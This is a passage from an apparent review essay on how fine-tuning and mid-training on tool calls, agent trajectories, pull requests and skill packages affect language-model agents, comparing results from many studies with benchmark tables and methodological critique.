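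Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in it. Its accuracy on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 7.5% to 40.4%. Fine-tuning on the same text without the calls raised it only to 9.6%.

The model also learned something about when to call a tool, without a stronger model to teach it. In one factual test, when it could call a tool only if the call was its top choice for the next token, it did so for 40% of the questions. It got 44.3% of the others right, compared with 34.9% on the whole test with tools disabled, so it was skipping the tool on questions it found easier. However, GPT-J could already write the calls after seeing a few examples in a prompt, so the tuning mostly made an occasional behaviour the default. The model never learned to use one tool's result in a call to another, because Schick and colleagues had generated each tool's calls separately,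 which left no chained calls in the training text.

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) focused on teaching a model facts about tools. They collected documentation for 1,645 machine-learning models that a programmer can load with a single call, had GPT-4 write ten requests for each, and tuned LLaMA-7B to answer a request with the right call. With no documentation in the prompt, the share of correct calls rose from 0% to between 59% and 84% across three model libraries. Format presumably explains part of the 0%, since a base model given only a request may not write code at all. GPT-4 didn't have this problem, but between 37% and 79% of its calls were to things that don't exist, compared with 5% to 11% for the tuned LLaMA. This is good evidence that tuning added facts, but it tells us little about unfamiliar tools, because the test used new requests for the same tools as in training.

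Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, did test unfamiliar tools. They gathered 16,464 working web APIs, which are interfaces for requesting data or services from another program, and ChatGPT wrote requests that needed one or several of them. Even GPT-4 often failed to complete such requests in a single run. Qin and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT explore a tree of possible actions, backing out of dead ends, and kept only the paths that succeeded, 126,486 in all. A LLaMA model tuned on these paths could use APIs absent from its training with only their documentation to go on, and performed about as well as ChatGPT. It also matched Gorilla on Gorilla's own benchmark without having trained on it. This looks like a policy, though ChatGPT wrote the requests, produced the solutions and also graded the results. (Its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 87% of the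 time.)

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 on a mix of ordinary chatbot conversations and whole trajectories from six kinds of task, including online shopping, database queries and household chores in a text-based simulator. To collect the trajectories, they had GPT-4, with some help from GPT-3.5, attempt the tasks, and they kept 1,866 trajectories with high scores. On the household chores, the 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6% to 86%. The table gives combined scores on six kinds of task that were not in the trajectories, scaled so that the average model in their comparison scores 1.

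| Tuning data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Trajectories only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

At the two smaller sizes, the conversations accounted for nearly all the improvement, and training on trajectories alone made the models much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Only the largest model gained much from adding trajectories to the conversations. Its score rose from 0.98 to 1.40, which is the best early evidence of a transferable policy. Zeng and colleagues concluded more cautiously that tuning had activated an ability Llama 2 already had. They had found that the untuned models often failed by repeating themselves or taking invalid actions, and that the tuned models did so much less.

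*Agent-FLAN* (2024) followed the same plan with Llama 2, mostly using the 7-billion-parameter model. It added ToolLLM's data to AgentTuning's six training tasks and reserved other tasks, including web browsing and science experiments, for testing. By then, high scores on the training tasks alone were no longer enough to support a claim about general agent ability.

### Storing a tool catalogue in the weights

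*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, May 2026) tested how far tuning can replace tool descriptions. It used AssetOpsBench, an industrial-maintenance benchmark in which a model plans tool calls to answer questions such as which of a chiller's possible failures its sensors could detect. Descriptions of the 23 tools take up about 2,200 tokens of a 2,400-token prompt. The researchers removed these descriptions and tuned two small instruct models on about 1,700 examples, some stating facts about the tools and others showing complete plans. QLoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

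| Model | Descriptions in the prompt | Match with the reference plan's tools (0–1) | Score from an AI judge (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, untuned | no | 0 | 1.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, untuned | yes | 0.47 | 2.88 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, tuned | no | 0.64 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | no | 0.61 | 3.78 |

No model could guess that the benchmark has a function called get_failure_mode_sensor_mapping, and the untuned Gemma scored zero without tool descriptions. The tuning must therefore have put facts about the tools into the weights. It is less clear why the tuned models beat an untuned one that had the descriptions. The tuned models had also practised writing plans in the style of the reference answers, and no run combined tuning with descriptions, so the experiment can't show that facts work better in the weights than in the prompt.

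Gemma's score from the judge depended on the mix of training examples. It was 3.90 after training on plans alone but only 2.59 after training on facts alone, lower than the untuned model scored with tool descriptions. Apparently a model learns a catalogue better by seeing the tools in use than by reading statements about them. Small differences mean little, because there were only 30 test scenarios and a second run of the main Gemma setup scored 3.88 instead of 3.60.

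The tuning reduced Gemma's accuracy on 100 general multiple-choice questions from 84% to 67%, and Qwen3-4B's from 75% to 46%. Both models are also limited to the tool catalogue they were trained on. With a prompted model, a developer who changes a tool can edit the prompt and see the effect on the next query. These models need new examples and another training run, though each run took less than an hour on one GPU. A bigger worry is that the agent may keep calling a withdrawn function, because the prompt has no schema listing the current ones.

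Patil and colleagues had tried a compromise in 2023. They added documentation to the training requests so that the model would learn to follow the current documentation. When a version trained without documentation was given pages found by an imperfect search, its accuracy dropped by 21.5% on one library and 47.6% on another. Storing facts about tools in the weights therefore suits a small catalogue that rarely changes, while an agent that has to keep up with new tools needs practice reading their documentation.

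### How a trajectory dataset is made

Teaching a policy requires demonstrations of complete tasks, with results the tools actually returned. The *Davinci-Tool* dataset from Yuan and colleagues shows how developers now produce such demonstrations.

Yuan and colleagues began with environments, each consisting of tools, data for the tools to act on, and a way to restore the starting state. They adapted existing systems from eight families, including simulated phone apps, online shops and command-line terminals. They also generated 191 small software systems from scratch, for uses ranging from hospital records to insurance claims, and tested each one's tools to find and repair faults. They then linked most of these into 246 larger worlds, each containing two to four systems that share records.

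The next step is to write the tasks. It's easy to write a request that the tools can't fulfil, so in the existing systems an agent explores first, and a model then writes a request for something the agent has already achieved. This approach builds on *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026). In the generated systems, each request comes with small programs that check whether the agent has met it. In one task, the agent must copy details from a note called "Cryo-EM Vendor Call" into a reminder on the user's phone, after confirming that the reminder belongs to that user.

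A strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then attempts each task from the restored starting state, while the harness runs every call and records the result. In the existing systems, the model also gets a guide based on the earlier exploration. Yuan and colleagues leave this guide out of the finished example, so the student has to learn to do the task without it.

After that they filter by outcome. In a generated system with checks $v_1, \dots, v_J$, they keep a trajectory $\tau$ that ends in state $s_H$ only if

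$$\prod_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{1}\left[v_j(\tau, s_H) = 1\right] = 1$$

Each factor is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so one failed check is enough to discard the trajectory. In the existing systems, a task that changes data must end in the same state as the exploration did, apart from details such as timestamps. When Zeng and colleagues skipped filtering for their 7-billion-parameter model, its score on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.47.

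The last step is to train on the assistant's tokens, with the tool results masked as in the calendar example. It is less settled whether the loss should include the assistant's written reasoning. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* sets up a comparison between training on everything the assistant writes and training only on its tool calls and final answers.

A collection of successful attempts may include few examples of recovering from mistakes. To add such examples, the developers of *Motif 3* (2026), a language model, tuned a preliminary model and found the decisions where its failed attempts went wrong. They created similar situations and added a corrected action for each. They then trained the final model from the pretrained checkpoint on these corrections, complete trajectories and other data.

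This way of making data supports the argument that demonstrations teach new skills, because the exploration, the guide and the filter all add information from the environment about what works, which neither model had beforehand. A student trained only on the teacher's usual behavior could at best learn to copy it.

### What 30,395 demonstrations added

The finished *Davinci-Tool* corpus contains about 400 million tokens, more than a hundred times as many as in LIMI's 78 trajectories. Its tasks average six tool calls each. Yuan and colleagues tuned the same starting model on each of the three sources separately and on several combinations. BFCL here means the multi-turn part of that benchmark. MCP-Atlas tests agents on varied tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking tools to models.

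| Tuning data | τ²-bench | BFCL | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| Existing systems | 78.9 | 57.4 | 28.1 |
| Generated single systems | 82.0 | 54.5 | 29.2 |
| Generated linked systems | 83.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 |
| Existing + single | 79.4 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Single + linked | 82.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| All three | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |

What the model learned for MCP-Atlas evidently depended on what the demonstrations contained. The model scored 47.2 after training on the 8,545 trajectories from linked systems, but only 31.5 after training on the other two sources combined, which had over twice as many trajectories and more tokens in total. If tuning only brought out an existing ability to use tools, each source should have helped about equally. The τ²-bench results look rather like that, because every source gives a large gain and the scores are close together. The smaller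 differences on MCP-Atlas deserve less attention, since Yuan and colleagues used only 89 of its tasks and a gap of 1.1 points is a single task.

The τ²-bench gain also deserves some suspicion. Nearly all of it came from telecom support, where the score rose from 36.0 to 96.5, while retail rose from 68.7 to 73.7. Tuning the same model on Toucan-1.5M, a larger public dataset, raised the telecom score to 89.5 and slightly lowered retail. Since two separately built datasets both fixed the telecom weakness, the model was probably missing something simple. But on MCP-Atlas, the model tuned on Toucan with the same training settings scored only 22.5.

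Yuan and colleagues also looked at tasks the model solved only after tuning, and compared the steps it took before and after. On MCP-Atlas, the tuned model stopped producing malformed final answers, which is an improvement in format. Its policy improved on BFCL, where it completed more of the required chain of calls and more often used one call's output as an argument in the next. The researchers kept the benchmarks' requests and starting states out of the training data, and BFCL supplies its own schemas, so memorised facts are unlikely to account for the gain.

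*Harness-Search* (2026) reports a smaller example of transfer, from tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 1,132 GPT-5.5 responses, all from one collection of search tasks. Recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds, rose by 8.6 points on that collection and by 13.2 on a benchmark of web searches. All the tests used the same harness, which divides work among a searcher, a memory and an auditor, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those roles.

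### Which demonstrations help

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 experiments on the choice of training data. In most, they varied one step of the pipeline, produced 10,000 trajectories and tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They then used the best choices to build a set of 100,000 trajectories and tuned Qwen3-32B on it. The tasks in this set came from software repairs, questions about everyday computer use, and questions about the cryptocurrency Tezos.

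| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal (financial analysis) | 9.3 | 44.0 |
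| Average | 22.8 | 44.8 |

Raoof and colleagues did not use the last five benchmarks until they had finished designing the dataset. The 41-point gain on medical records is therefore hard to explain by facts about the tools or by choices fitted to the test. But the programming score hardly changed. All the trajectories came from a single command-line harness, which was also one of the harnesses used in the tests. The model plausibly learned how to work in a terminal (look around, run a command, read the output, decide what to do next) without becoming a much better programmer. This counts as a policy because it carries over to new subjects, but it may be limited to one kind of harness.

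The source of the tasks made the largest difference. Across 95 sources, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model fixed between 0% and 32% of the bugs in a 100-task version of SWE-bench. Synthetic bug reports helped most with software repair, questions from a computer-help forum helped most with command-line tasks, and a mixture of the four best sources did well at both. AgentTuning's operating-system tasks from 2023 ranked last. The model fixed about 5% of the bugs before any tuning and none after training on those tasks.

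GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five candidate teachers on the benchmarks but produced the weakest students, which averaged 11.9 compared with 18.2 for students of the older GLM-4.7. So a stronger model isn't necessarily a better teacher. Dropping trajectories of fewer than five turns worked better than the other filters, even with the same number of training tokens, and so did choosing tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses. Perhaps a student learns more from a teacher that shows more of its steps.

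Adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping between about 32,000 and 100,000 trajectories, much as extra examples of the same kind had done little for LIMA. Rewording the tasks worked better. Scores kept rising when Raoof and colleagues expanded 997 Tezos questions into more than 21,000 versions without adding new underlying problems.

Their RL experiments provide the strongest support for the view that demonstrations add something. Applying RL directly to Qwen3-8B raised its average score on three benchmarks only from 2.7 to 3.6. Tuning on 10,000 demonstrations raised it to 15.1, and RL after that raised it to 21.7. The model learned little of these skills by trial and error until it had seen them demonstrated.

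Part of Qwen3-8B's jump probably came from learning the format, which made its first successes possible, rather than from learning new skills. But a format should take only a few hundred examples to learn, and the 32-billion model was still improving when its training set grew from about 32,000 to 100,000 trajectories. It gained 7.7 points on the 100-task SWE-bench and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. These runs have the same limitation as LIMI and *Davinci-Tool*, because they all began with models that had already been through post-training.

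## The case for agent data before instruction tuning

The dispute so far has been about what happens when a model trained on general text is first trained on demonstrations. Some developers now try to avoid that situation by adding plans, tool calls and records of software work to mid-training, so that the base model has already been trained on a great deal of agent-like text before instruction tuning begins. Most of their experiments also start from models with no post-training, so earlier post-training confounds the results less than in the experiments on LIMI, *Davinci-Tool* and OpenThoughts-Agent.

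### AgentFounder and the two jobs of tuning

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued for this approach with AgentFounder, a web-research agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. In their view, instruction tuning a general base model has to teach it both how to behave as an agent, such as how to split up a question or what to do when a search finds nothing, and how to imitate an expert's exact steps. They think these aims conflict. There are usually several sensible ways to continue a search, but the loss rewards only the recorded one, so a model that can't yet weigh the options copies particular paths. Nor can anyone collect enough complete, high-quality trajectories to cover every situation. If the base model already behaves somewhat like an agent, instruction tuning only has to teach it to imitate the expert's steps.

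They therefore trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on roughly 300 billion extra tokens before SFT. Real web searches on that scale would cost far too much, so they generated the data without running any tools.

To make new problems, a language model rewrites web pages, encyclopedia articles and old search results as short statements, filed under the person, place or thing they concern. Under "Paris" there might be the Louvre's visitor numbers for 2024, a bedbug outbreak in 2023 and the aircraft orders at the 2025 air show. The model then combines several statements into a puzzle. One asks which buyer, at the air show in the city with the pyramid-fronted museum, placed as many firm orders as options. (The answer is Riyadh Air, with 25 of each.)

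For each puzzle, the model writes an analysis and a first action, such as a search query, without running it. Generating only this first step takes few resources, and Su and colleagues found that its quality correlates strongly with success on the whole task. A judge model then discards first steps that are unlikely to lead to the facts behind the puzzle, which raised the share of good steps from about half to 82%. Other examples train the model for the end of a task, when the agent has its information and must reason to an answer. In these, the model guesses the answer from memory and then corrects its reasoning using the facts it is given.

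Su and colleagues also reuse old trajectories, including failed ones. At each step, a model adds several alternative thoughts and tool calls. The text lists all the options in random order, followed by the agent's choice and its real result. It ends with whether the attempt succeeded. This format is meant to teach the base model to choose between options, since an ordinary trajectory shows only one path. But the alternatives are never tried, so the text can't show that the chosen option was better.

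To measure the effect, they ran the same SFT on both the original base model and the mid-trained one, with each of three datasets. BrowseComp tests the ability to find facts that are hard to locate on the web, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. Each cell gives the score without mid-training and then the score with it.

| SFT data | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | HLE |
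|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 29.8 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
| B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 44.3 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

All twelve comparisons favour mid-training, by about six points on average. GAIA has only 103 questions here, so the one-point gain with dataset B amounts to one question. SFT still seems to account for most of the improvement, and a general base model is evidently a workable starting point. The released, post-trained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.5 on English BrowseComp and 35.9 on GAIA when given tools, whereas the plain base model reached 26.9 and 67.0 after SFT on dataset A.

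Mid-training also let the agent solve more questions at least some of the time. After 50 billion tokens of the puzzle data and the same SFT, pass@1 on English BrowseComp rose by 4.5 points and pass@3 by 11.9. Adding the rewritten trajectories to that mixture changed little. Pass@1 rose by 3.1 points on Chinese BrowseComp, stayed the same on the English version and fell by 2.9 on GAIA.

The evidence for the conflict itself is indirect. After the same 1,340 steps of SFT, the loss was 0.87 for the plain base model and 0.80 for the one with the most mid-training. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that the mid-trained model had less left to learn from SFT. But the mid-training text included leftover trajectories from earlier rounds of post-training, and a model predicts familiar kinds of text better whether or not a conflict existed. The baseline also had no extra training, while AgentFounder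 had up to 315 billion more tokens. Some of its gain might have come from ordinary text, so the ablation needs a control trained on an equal amount of general data.

### Records of software work

Software development leaves better records than web research does. A pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, often includes a description of the problem, the discussion and the final fix. But it doesn't show how the developer found the right files or what they read before editing.

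*daVinci-Dev* (2026) reconstructs that process for millions of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. (The project is separate from *daVinci-Agency* and *Davinci-Tool*.) Each training text contains the reported issue, the full contents of the files that the pull request changed, a summary written by a language model, and the edits in order, with clearer commit messages in place of the agent's reasoning. The texts total 68.6 billion tokens. The reconstruction is partly fictional, though, because the pipeline works backwards from the finished fix, so the "agent" always goes straight to the right files and never runs a test.

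The researchers also had GLM-4.6 attempt real tasks in working copies of software projects, which produced about 74,000 trajectories. Three-quarters ended with failing tests. The researchers kept these failed trajectories for mid-training because they show errors and how an agent responds to them.

They tested the result on SWE-bench Verified, using base models from the Qwen2.5 family and two SFT datasets. The smaller is a public set of 0.11 billion tokens, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The larger has 0.7 billion tokens from the GLM-4.6 trajectories that passed their tests.

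| Mid-training data | 32B, smaller SFT set | 32B, larger SFT set | 72B, smaller SFT set | 72B, larger SFT set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 53.0 | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Pull requests | 39.5 | 54.1 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Pull requests and trajectories | – | 56.1 | – | 58.5 |

Mid-training on pull requests added 8.4 points to the 72-billion-parameter model's score with the smaller SFT set, but only 1.6 points with the larger one. The base model could therefore get much of the benefit of 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests from better demonstrations, with about a hundredth as many tokens.

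Another comparison supports the same conclusion. When the researchers mid-trained the two models on only the Python pull requests (41.9 billion tokens) and then fine-tuned them on the larger SFT set, the models scored 52.9 and 56.5, practically the same as with no mid-training. SWE-bench Verified is a Python benchmark, so the data closest to the test added almost nothing on their own. Scores rose only when the mixture also included trajectories or pull requests in other programming languages. The differences are small, but they suggest that breadth matters more than similarity to the test.

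In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mid-trained a Qwen3-Next model on trajectories alone. They turned pull requests into 807,693 software tasks that a program can check, ran Qwen3-Coder on them in five harnesses, and kept 500,000 successful trajectories, or 30 billion tokens. Over 2,000 training steps, the Qwen3-Next model's score rose from 50.3% to more than 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to more than 46% on a version with several programming languages.

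This experiment shows that training on trajectories still helps at this scale. We can't conclude that the training works better before SFT than as part of it, because a model that starts at 50.3% can already work as an agent and the experiment has no pair of checkpoints that went through the same SFT.

### Tool manuals and written skills

Besides trajectories, which each record what one agent did on one occasion, a base model can learn from text that explains how tools work. For *ToolCPT*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 5.1 million pieces of code that could plausibly serve as an agent's tools and created a "playbook" for each, covering how it works, what it is for, how it interacts with other tools, and examples of right and wrong use. The playbooks total 18 billion tokens. They argue that tuning on tool calls alone teaches calling patterns, which work poorly with unfamiliar tools,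 and that models should learn about tools earlier in training. They report gains on several standard benchmarks.

*SPT* (Sun, Li and Cheng, 2026) used instructions that people had already written for agents, in the form of skills. A skill is a package of files that explains how to do a kind of task. For example, a skill for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, tells the agent which background file to read before asking any questions, gives a template for the hypothesis, and refers to a separate guide for working out the sample size. Sun and colleagues gathered 38,040 skills from a public repository and placed each supporting file in the training text directly after the line that first mentions it. They also removed skills that contained material from their benchmarks.

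Sun and colleagues' main experiment includes the control that AgentFounder lacked. It starts from three base models with 1.6, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each taken after a single stage of general pretraining. A model had either no mid-training or one pass over 347.8 million tokens of general text from the Dolmino corpus, agent trajectories from the AgentBank collection, or skills. They then tuned every model on function calls or on general instructions, computing the loss only on the assistant's tokens. The scores are averages over four agent benchmarks and five training runs.

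| Base model and SFT data | No mid-training | General text | Trajectories | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeCo 1.6B, function calls | 13.9 | 18.2 | 20.6 | 25.4 |
| MeCo 1.6B, general instructions | 12.9 | 15.6 | 18.0 | 22.1 |
| Instella 3B, function calls | 21.4 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 38.4 |
| Instella 3B, general instructions | 20.5 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 33.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B, function calls | 28.5 | 33.3 | 44.1 | 53.5 |
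| OLMo-3 7B, general instructions | 26.5 | 30.4 | 41.0 | 45.8 |

The order is the same in every row. For OLMo-3 with function calls, general text produced about a fifth of the gain that skills did, so most of the benefit came from the content rather than from more training. Scores on six general benchmarks changed by less than a point. In a small extra experiment, skills kept their advantage after RL on mathematics and instruction following.

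The separate benchmark scores for OLMo-3 with function calls are less uniform:

| Benchmark | No mid-training | General text | Trajectories | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank (calling APIs) | 28.2 | 36.5 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| MetaTool (choosing tools) | 20.9 | 22.9 | 49.2 | 53.1 |
| APTBench (agent tasks turned into questions) | 25.3 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 40.0 |
| ToolEyes (reasoning about tools) | 39.6 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 67.5 |

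More than half of the lead that skills have over trajectories comes from ToolEyes. On API-Bank and MetaTool, the lead is only about four points.

The benchmarks mostly test the use of software tools, but only 11% of the AgentBank tokens concern code, the command line or databases. About 44% concern household chores and similar tasks in simulated worlds. Trajectories closer to software use might have done as well as the skills or better, so it is too early to conclude that skills are better than trajectories in general.

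The order of the files within each package also mattered a great deal. After general instruction tuning, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 22.1 with the files in their proper order, 16.1 when Sun and colleagues shuffled them, and 15.6 with general text instead of skills. Shuffling separated instructions from the material they refer to, and this removed nearly all the advantage of skills over general text. The result fits Shemla and colleagues' finding that a model learns little from isolated facts about tools.

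Mixing had a larger effect than any of these choices. The 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 38.6 when trained on 30% skills and 70% Dolmino, compared with 22.1 when trained on the same number of tokens of skills alone. It also outscored the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that general text helps a model apply the workflows to varied tasks. However, they tested mixing only with skills, and trajectories might improve just as much. All of these models are small by present standards, and none of the benchmarks involves a long, interactive task.

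### What mid-training added to Nemotron 3.5 Super

NVIDIA ran a comparison on a much larger model and with real agent tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a mid-training stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA's reasoning is that general pretraining contains almost no agent interactions and mostly uses texts too short to hold a whole software project. SFT data, on the other hand, are mostly synthetic, and a very long SFT stage can reduce what the model later gains from RL. The mid-training stage used 65.4 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens:

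| Data | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| GitHub issues with the project's code and the accepted fix | 41% |
| Whole code repositories, with related files placed together | 20% |
| Agent trajectories from many harnesses | 10% |
| Histories of code changes | 3% |
| Logs from building and testing software | 1% |
| Data repeated from general pretraining | 20% |
| Data repeated from the long-context stage | 5% |

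NVIDIA then ran identical SFT on the checkpoints from before and after this stage, using an experimental agent mixture of about 33 billion tokens. Scores changed very little on benchmarks run with OpenHands, the harness NVIDIA normally uses for its tests. SWE-bench Multilingual went from 65.9 to 65.6 and SWE-bench Pro from 52.1 to 51.7, both within the usual variation of about a point. BrowseComp rose from 64.2 to 65.0. The clearest improvement on a standard benchmark was on DeepSWE, a set of long and difficult software tasks, where the score rose from 6.4 to 10.4.

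The results in other harnesses were quite different:

| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, SFT only | SWE-bench Verified, mid-training and SFT | Terminal-Bench 2.1, SFT only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, mid-training and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 71.3 | 71.9 | – | – |
| Pi | 57.4 | 67.8 | 30.3 | 35.2 |
| OpenCode | 54.4 | 65.8 | 35.2 | 38.2 |
| Hermes | 59.8 | 63.2 | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Codex | 48.4 | 61.8 | 27.0 | 39.7 |
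| Claude Code | 53.8 | 58.0 | 39.7 | 43.5 |

Across the five harnesses other than OpenHands, the average gain was 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench. The model gained the most on both benchmarks in Codex, where it had been weakest.

Mid-training did not raise the OpenHands score, as it should have if it had simply made the model better at repairing software. Before mid-training, the model could already fix about 71% of these bugs in one harness, but only 48% to 60% in the others. Mid-training helped it use more of that ability with different tools and formats, so it contributed more to reliability than to skill. The DeepSWE result is an exception, and may mean that the hardest tasks did benefit from new knowledge.

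The ablation doesn't show which part of the mixture was responsible. The trajectories came from many harnesses, so the model may just have become familiar with more kinds of interface. They made up only about 6.5 billion tokens, a fifth as much data as the SFT that followed. The ablation also lacked a control trained on 65.4 billion tokens of general text. In SPT's much smaller experiment, a general-text control produced gains of three to five points, but its base models had had no mid-training, whereas Nemotron had already been through several further stages.

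Mid-training also badly damaged Nemotron's ability to handle long contexts. Its score on RULER-1M, which tests how well a model finds and uses information spread over a million tokens, fell from 79.9 to 33.5, presumably because it had trained on 65 billion tokens in sequences a quarter of a million tokens long. NVIDIA raised the score to 81.0 with only 9 billion more tokens of long-context training. The software benchmarks did not reveal the problem, so a developer who ran only those would have released an agent that lost track of very long tasks.

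### Estimating agent ability in a base model

NVIDIA needed 33 billion tokens of SFT to measure the effect of its mid-training. Testing the base model directly would take less compute, but a base model can't follow the instructions of a normal agent benchmark or keep up an exchange with a harness. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by turning agent tasks into questions that a base model can answer by continuing a text.

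The questions are drawn from successful trajectories and other records of real work. For a planning question, the model reads a trajectory up to some step and chooses the best next step from several options. In one software repair example, the right answer is to rerun the test script to see whether the bug is gone. The wrong answers come from later in the same trajectory, so they are sensible steps taken too early. For an action question, the model writes the next command, which must match the recorded one exactly. Other questions test skills such as finding the faulty lines in a file or matching a report's claims to a web page. There are 3,727 questions on software and 2,255 on web research, and most include three worked examples in the prompt.

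General benchmarks predict agent performance poorly. Qin and colleagues point to six models whose base versions all scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but whose post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on programming and school mathematics were little better as predictors. Base-model scores on APTBench correlated much more strongly with the later SWE-bench Verified scores, and the correlation was stronger still after Qin and colleagues removed the questions with very long prompts.

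Base models of similar size also score differently on the benchmark. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8 on the software questions, compared with 24.3 for SmolLM3-3B and 22.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. Qin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to whether the pretraining data suited agents. That is plausible, but they compared finished models from different companies, which differ in far more than their share of agent data.

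The same problem affects the prediction of later results. A company that puts agent data into pretraining probably also invests heavily in agent post-training, so its models could score well on both tests even if one score doesn't cause the other. The comparison covers only a few models, and some of the questions come from SWE-bench tasks, which makes it less surprising that they predict a SWE-bench score. Individual scores can also be misleading. GLM-4.5 got none of the next commands right in software repair, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air got 27% right. The larger model is one of the best on SWE-bench Verified after post-training, so it probably failed on the answer format. APTBench is most convincing for comparing successive checkpoints of one model, where the format problems and the later post-training stay the same.

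### Is it only instruction tuning under another name?

Mid-training and SFT use the same arithmetic, and a trajectory is the same text in either stage. If a developer trains on demonstrations for 30 billion tokens and calls it mid-training, it is fair to ask whether anything but the name has changed. These projects differ in several ways that bear on the answer:

| Project | Training text | Tokens | Left out of the loss |
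|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFounder | Synthetic plans and reasoning, and trajectories rewritten as choices | up to 315 billion | nothing |
| daVinci-Dev | Pull requests in an agent's order, with about 6% trajectories | 73.1 billion | nothing |
| SWE-Universe | Successful trajectories | 30 billion | nothing |
| SPT | Skill packages, alone or mixed with general text | 0.35 billion | nothing |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Software records in their original format, with 10% trajectories | 65.4 billion | tool results in trajectories |

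The objection is largely right for trajectories. SWE-Universe produces and filters its trajectories in much the same way as Davinci-Tool does for SFT. NVIDIA describes the trajectories in its mixture as SFT-style data and keeps their share small for that reason.

*daVinci-Dev* has the most direct evidence, because it tested models after mid-training without any SFT. The 72-billion-parameter model fixed 47.1% of the bugs after mid-training on trajectories alone, and 54.8% when the mixture also included Python pull requests. The trajectories had evidently taught the model to work as an agent, which SFT is supposed to do. Using trajectories in both stages added little. With the Python pull requests and the larger SFT set held constant, adding trajectories to mid-training raised the final score from 56.5 to 57.8, and from 52.9 to 53.6 in the smaller model.

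Ordinary SFT on only the successful trajectories, however, scored 56.6, well above the 47.1 from mid-training on all of them. Unlike mid-training, SFT masked the user's words and the tool results, left out the failures and went through the data five times. Any of these could explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues deliberately leave tool results in the loss instead of masking them, because they want the model to learn how code behaves. This is more reasonable than the calendar example might suggest. A careful reader can often work out from a program and a test whether the test will fail, so training on the result rewards understanding the program. The argument is much weaker for web searches, where AgentFounder also leaves the results in the loss.

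NVIDIA masks tool results in trajectories but includes raw software logs as ordinary text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar recipe. It adds logs because agents read them constantly and pull requests contain none, and it also masks repetitive formatting in the pull-request data. Because the projects differ in many other ways, their scores can't show which kind of mask is best.

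The objection has much less force against pull requests, playbooks and skills, because training on them is ordinary pretraining with a better choice of documents. They don't show an assistant responding to a request, and a model trained on them still needs SFT before it can act. In *daVinci-Dev*, only the mixtures with trajectories produced a working agent without SFT. Yet these texts improved the final agent in several experiments, and in SPT they improved it more than trajectories of the same length did. They are also far more plentiful than demonstrations could be, since people write them for their own purposes.

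Agent data in mid-training also complicates LIMI's claim that a model needs few demonstrations. Su and colleagues note that GLM-4.5, the model behind LIMI, had synthetic trajectories in its mid-training, so it had been trained on demonstrations of this kind even before its post-training.

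## The case that it depends on the base model

A fourth view is that pretraining and instruction tuning do not make fixed contributions, because what tuning adds depends on what the model could already do. LIMI used 78 trajectories to tune a model that its developers had already trained on agent data. The same trajectories might do little for a model without that training. AgentTuning gives some support for this, since training on its trajectories alone made the smaller Llama 2 models worse at unfamiliar tasks but the largest one better.

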